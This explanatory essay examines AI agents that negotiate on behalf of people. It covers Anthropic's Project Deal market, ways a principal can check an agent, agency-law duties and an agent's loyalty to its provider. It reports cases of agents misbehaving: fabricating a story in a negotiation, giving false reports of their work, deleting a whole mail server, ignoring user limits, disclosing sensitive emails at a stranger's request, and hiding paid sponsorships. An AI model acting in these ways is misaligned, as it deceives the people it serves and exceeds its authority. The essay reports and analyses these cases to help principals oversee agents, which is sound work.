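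The agents should judge finished offers because changing the model also changes bargaining skill. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they did when the agents were equally capable. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports on more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. As agents became more capable, the two sides gained more in total, but stronger agents also took more from weaker ones. A buyer who overpays because of a weak agent has not had their preferences replaced. Differences in skill may also help explain why the model mattered more than the instructions when Anthropic reran the book market in Project Swap, its follow-up to Project Deal. Upgrading only one side's model would change how the gains are split, but upgrading both at once might not.

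Variations on the test could separate the other routes:

- **Habit or default:** add an explicit instruction, such as "refuse anything below $5,000". A default should give way to it, but a habit of conceding may survive.
- **The provider's stake:** keep the model and the profile the same, and change only whether the provider earns a commission.
- **The interview:** assign people at random to different interviewers, and measure their trade-off weights with the same neutral questions before and after.
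- **An aim of the agent's own:** offer two deals that are equally good for the principal, and attach something the model tends to choose to one of them.

No published experiment seems to have combined these for a negotiator.

### What this does to delegates and trustees

Under the delegate model, an agent that fills a gap in its instructions with its own defaults exceeds its authority, unless the principal told it to use its judgment there. No mandate covers everything, so a delegate that never used a default would have to ask questions constantly. A principal can address this fairly easily by granting discretion over terms below a certain value and keeping control of the rest. An interview that steers the principal is a more serious problem for the delegate model, because the agent can help produce the principal's wishes and then follow them exactly.

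A trustee may use its own judgment to fill gaps, but a default isn't a judgment about the principal. If the agent would choose the fixed fee both for a freelancer with a year's savings and for one who can't pay next month's rent, it hasn't considered what would be good for either of them. A trustee's decisions should change with the principal's circumstances, and the test with Ana and Ben can show whether they change enough.

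The problem is probably worse under the trustee model, because wider discretion leaves more terms to the AI model's defaults and the agent can later defend each one as its view of the principal's interests. The votes that Fulay and colleagues collected moved towards the models' own positions when the models judged voters' interests. If a founder gives a trustee wide discretion, the model's attitude to risk may therefore determine who controls the board, as well as the minor clauses that the founder was happy to leave to the agent.

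## How a principal can detect and limit misrepresentation

If an AI model's attitude to risk determines who controls the founder's board, the founder may never find out, because principals almost never see the contract a different agent would have signed. People also seem to be poor at choosing an agent. Participants in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment were not significantly better than chance at picking the more accurate of two.

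### Project Deal

The best evidence that principals can overlook a worse result comes from Project Deal, a market Anthropic ran among its staff in December 2025 and described in April 2026. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend and bargained without consulting its principal again, even to approve a deal. Anthropic says agents should not work this way outside an experiment.

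The agents traded in four markets at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people later exchanged the goods their agents had traded. That market produced 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

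Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. On average, it sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in markets where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants thought the two models' deals were equally fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06.

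Participants also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. This doesn't prove that nobody could tell the difference, because the group was too small to reveal a mild preference and people's results differed in goods as well as prices. An average fairness rating near 4 could also hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. But outside an experiment, a principal would see only one result and have even less information to judge it by.

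Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the gap was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who gave the instruction didn't pay less. A principal could easily give such an instruction and feel protected by it, even though it may have little effect.

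One agent judged its principal's taste well but bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because it lacked the information that he had one. In another exchange, about borrowing a colleague's dog for a day, an agent made up a story about having just moved house.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading small things with colleagues, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They may have been unusually forgiving. Someone whose agent was negotiating their rent would probably examine its work more closely, though it isn't obvious what they should check.

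### Checks before the talks

A principal can check an agent in at least six ways. The times in this table are illustrative figures for the freelancer's contract.

| Check | Error it can catch | Freelancer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Test the agent on choices it hasn't seen | Wrong trade-off weights | 5 minutes |
| Have the agent read back its model | Guesses that fill gaps | 10 minutes |
| Have a second model read the interview | Misreadings by the first model | 5 minutes |
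| Limit the agent's authority | Terms the freelancer could never accept | 5 minutes |
| Set a threshold for returning to the freelancer | Decisions on issues nobody foresaw | 15 minutes for three questions |
| Ratify the deal | A deal that is worse than none | 15 minutes |

For the test, the freelancer chooses between pairs of contracts without showing the agent the answers, then counts how many the agent predicts correctly. The count means little if the test is short. Suppose an agent that has learned about the freelancer gets 74% of the questions right and one that hasn't gets 65%, as in the lottery experiment. On ten questions, the first will score eight or more about half the time, and the second about a quarter of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take well over a hundred questions.

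The individual mistakes are more useful. If the agent expects the freelancer to choose the high fee with the early deadline, but the freelancer chose the low fee with the late deadline, a single question has revealed an error that would ruin the deal. The questions should therefore resemble deals that are likely to come up. But an agent that passes the test may still give up the late deadline under pressure, because predicting a choice is a different task from bargaining for it.

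The agent can also read its model of the freelancer back to them and mark each item as something they said, something it inferred or something it assumed.

| What the agent believes | Where the belief comes from |
|---|---|
| A later deadline matters more to you than a higher fee | Said: "Time matters more to me than money" |
| The weights are about 30 and 70 | Inferred: you chose 12 extra days as a fair exchange for $1,000 |
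| You would rather have a fixed fee than a share of the sales | Assumed: the subject never came up |

The freelancer should start with the assumptions, because the model's defaults are most likely to appear there. A line such as "You don't own a snowboard (assumed)" would have kept one Anthropic employee from ending up with a second snowboard.

But the same model writes the labels, and it may be wrong about where its beliefs came from. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites research in which models gave plausible reasons for their answers but left out what had actually influenced them. An agent could likewise label its own suggestion as something the freelancer said. Software can guard against this by requiring an exact quotation from the freelancer's side of the transcript for every item marked "said". This check takes none of the freelancer's time.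 Reading a long list does take time, and only 8 of 91 Habermolt users ever revised an opinion their agent had written. The agent should therefore start the list with the few items that could change its choice of deal.

The freelancer can get a second opinion from another company's model, which reads the interview without the first agent's notes and predicts what the freelancer would choose. The freelancer then has to answer only the questions on which the two models disagree. Suppose each model is wrong about a quarter of the choices between two deals. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 37.5% of the time and make the same mistake only about 6% of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, they will never disagree, and the freelancer will be falsely reassured. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

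A second model can also compare the agent's reports with the messages it exchanged with the client. That could catch false reports like those Pan and colleagues found in about 13% of cases, but one more company then learns the freelancer's minimum fee.

### Limits and interruptions

A negotiating agent may break limits set in its prompt. Stanford HAI reports that agents don't always follow their users' constraints, and gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. A principal is safer using separate software to block any acceptance that breaks a limit, much as Paliskara and colleagues blocked group orders until an agent had read its messages. Once set up, the block needs no further attention from the principal.

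A limit can't prevent a poor deal that falls within it, and the wrong limit can block a good one. Suppose the freelancer demands at least $4,500 and at least 42 days. This rules out $4,000 with 56 days, which is worth 70 points to the freelancer, but allows the even split, which is worth 50. A minimum total score of 50 points would allow both deals if the agent had the right weights. But with mistaken weights of 80 and 20, the agent would score the better deal at 20 points and block it. Separate limits on each issue work even when the agent's model is wrong, so they are best for terms the freelancer could not accept.

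A threshold for returning to the principal deals with surprises, such as an investor's last-minute demand for the right to force a sale. Relying on the agent alone to notice when it has reached the threshold is risky. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that recognised it should consult its owner before acting on someone else's request involving the owner's files, then complied without asking. Some triggers should therefore be events that ordinary software can detect, such as the appearance of a type of clause that the mandate doesn't mention.

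### What approval leaves out

In the notation for scoring deals, a principal with reservation value r should approve a deal x if

u(x) ≥ r

If y is the best deal the other side would have accepted, the principal's loss is u(y) − u(x). But the test for approval doesn't include y, so the freelancer would approve the 50-point split without learning about the 70-point trade.

People can miss a better deal even when they negotiate for themselves. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, pairs of people bargained over the sale of a web domain. After 75 pairs reached a deal, an AI interviewed both sides and proposed a replacement, which both people accepted in 65 pairs. All but two of the 75 proposals kept the original price. The improvements came from other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Every proposal included such terms, but only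 12 of the 75 original deals included anything besides a price.

People who went through this process rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in a control group. Some of the difference may come from the interview itself or from the promise of a deal that was good for both sides, since the control group had neither. The sale was also fictional, so nobody had to live with the new terms.

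Howard Raiffa proposed this kind of second round in 1985 and called it a "post-settlement settlement". A second round can make honesty safer. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide that while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once both sides have a binding deal to fall back on, the buyer can admit the urgency and ask for a quick transfer.

Earlier software for these second rounds had little success. In one study of 163 pairs whose deals had room for improvement, only 21 improved them. One reason may be that the software relied on preferences people had stated before the talks. In another study, participants said their preferences had changed during the negotiation, which made the suggested packages unattractive. An agent should therefore interview its principal again after the negotiation, before trying to improve the deal.

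A representative could make ratification more informative by bringing back two or three packages that the other side would accept, along with a log of the offers it refused. If the freelancer saw $4,000 and 56 days among the refused offers, they would easily see that the agent had the weights wrong. Software should compile the log from the messages, because an agent that undervalued an offer might leave it out of a summary it wrote itself.

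The agent also needs to make clear to the other side that no deal is final until the principal approves it. Under American agency law, a principal bears the consequences of what an agent does within its authority, including the agent's mistakes.

### The duties a human agent owes

The law gives human agents duties partly because principals can't watch or specify everything their agents do. In the United States, these duties come mostly from court decisions, which the American Law Institute summarises in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Cheong and colleagues focus on four of them. An agent must act solely for the principal (loyalty), stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions (obedience), be as competent and diligent as other agents in similar circumstances (care), and tell the principal whatever it knows that the principal would want to know (disclosure).

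Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain how the law deals with incomplete instructions. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail has implied authority to choose the courier. If the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. The duty of loyalty covers much of what the instructions leave out, because everything the agent does in its role must be for the principal's benefit. A human agent who filled gaps according to their own tastes, without considering the client, would have trouble defending those choices.

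Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents can't yet fulfil any of the four duties:

- **Loyalty:** the companies that train and run the agent shape its behaviour, and it can't reliably tell its principal from a stranger. In one case, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.
- **Obedience:** agents miss instructions, especially in long or complicated tasks, and sometimes follow instructions they should refuse.
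- **Care:** no profession has set a standard for a competent AI agent, and an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email.
- **Disclosure:** agents often express too much confidence, and they may not know what they have done. One said it had deleted some names that were still in its working context.

Better models may weaken parts of this argument. Some of the studies behind it date from 2022 and 2023, and human agents also forget instructions and overestimate what they know. The point about deterrence is harder to answer, because software can't lose money, a reputation or even its freedom the way a broker who cheats a client can.

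The obvious alternative is to make a company liable. But one company may train the model, another run it and a third build the agent, and a principal who gets a bad deal can't easily show which of them caused it. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain harms, and rules that put the burden of proof on whichever company holds the evidence. They cite the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as a precedent for dividing duties among several firms. A duty on a company would help the freelancer more than a duty on software, because a company can pay compensation.

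Courts have so far said more about people on the other side of the deal than about principals. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible after its chatbot promised a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. That reasoning protects someone who relies on a company's agent, but it doesn't help a freelancer whose own agent accepted poor terms. Cheong and colleagues also mention a New York bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal advice and let users sue the chatbots' providers. An agent that explains an indemnity clause to its principal could come close to giving such advice.

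### Loyalty to the provider

Suppose a user wants to buy something for less than $500, and an AI agent finds it for $425 and $450. The agent buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. Riedl and Desai use this example to explain what they call the "agentic loyalty problem". A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

Most of the six checks would miss this. The agent understood the user, kept within the limit and had no reason to ask a question. The user would ratify the purchase without knowing about the lower price, and a log compiled by the same provider might omit that price. The user would have a better chance of finding out by sending an unconnected company's agent to the same market.

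This kind of behaviour already occurs in tests. Cheong and colleagues report that, when operators' prompts gave them reason to, most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship from users. In the later shopping experiment, a short request from the user removed the effect, so telling an agent to ignore sponsorship takes little effort. In a negotiation, a contract that bars the provider from taking commission from the other side would be safer.

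An agent's loyalty should have limits, though. If the founder asked for help hiding the company's debts, the agent should follow the provider's safety rules instead. Cheong and colleagues accept this, and warn that an agent that ignored such rules to serve its user would be dangerous. The principal has more reason to object to interests the provider hides than to rules it publishes.

AI companies have started to consider what these agents owe each side. In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve their clients while respecting a fair outcome. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) attributes the report to two people with knowledge of the matter. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026) says Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms", such as how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other agent. The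 company has also explored asking users to sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment, and these are reported ideas under discussion, not a published policy.

A signed document would make it easier to prove that an agent exceeded its authority. But it wouldn't show whether the agent understood what the principal wanted, and the provider might use it to argue that the principal had accepted the risk.

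Fairness to the other side can also conflict with loyalty to the principal. In Anthropic's book market, 凤凰网 reports, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower, so that every participant would get a book. The principals may well have approved, since they were employees trading with colleagues. But an agent with a strict duty of loyalty would need to ask its principal before accepting a worse result to benefit others.

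### What checking costs

Shahidi and colleagues describe people who use agents as trading the quality of a decision against the effort they save. Every check that needs the principal's attention reduces that saving. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which also takes time.

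Whether checking is worthwhile depends mainly on the stakes. The $1,000 fee range is worth 30 points to the freelancer, so the 20 points lost through the mistaken weights are worth about $667. If the chance of that mistake is one in four, the freelancer loses about $167 on average by delegating without checks. The six checks in the table take 55 minutes, or $55 if the freelancer's time is worth $60 an hour. They are worthwhile if together they prevent at least a third of the expected loss.

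On a job a tenth of the size, the expected loss would be about $17, so the same checks would cost more than they could save. In Project Deal, sellers with the weaker model lost an average of $2.68 per item, which is less than the value of three minutes of a principal's time at $60 an hour. For deals that small, a principal can reasonably use only automatic checks, such as a spending limit enforced by software.

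A company with many small contracts can check a random sample. If its agent makes a visible mistake in 10% of 200 contracts, a person who reads 20 of them has about an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. The sample won't reveal mistakes that leave no trace in the record, such as a preference that the agent never asked about.

A freelancer with two contracts a year can't do this, but a consumer group could do it for thousands of freelancers. It could send invented principals with known preferences to several agent services and compare the deals they got. Anthropic found the gap between the prices Opus and Haiku negotiated in a similar way, by comparing sales of the same items across its markets. Such tests could also expose a provider that favours sellers who pay it, and freelancers would only need to read the results.
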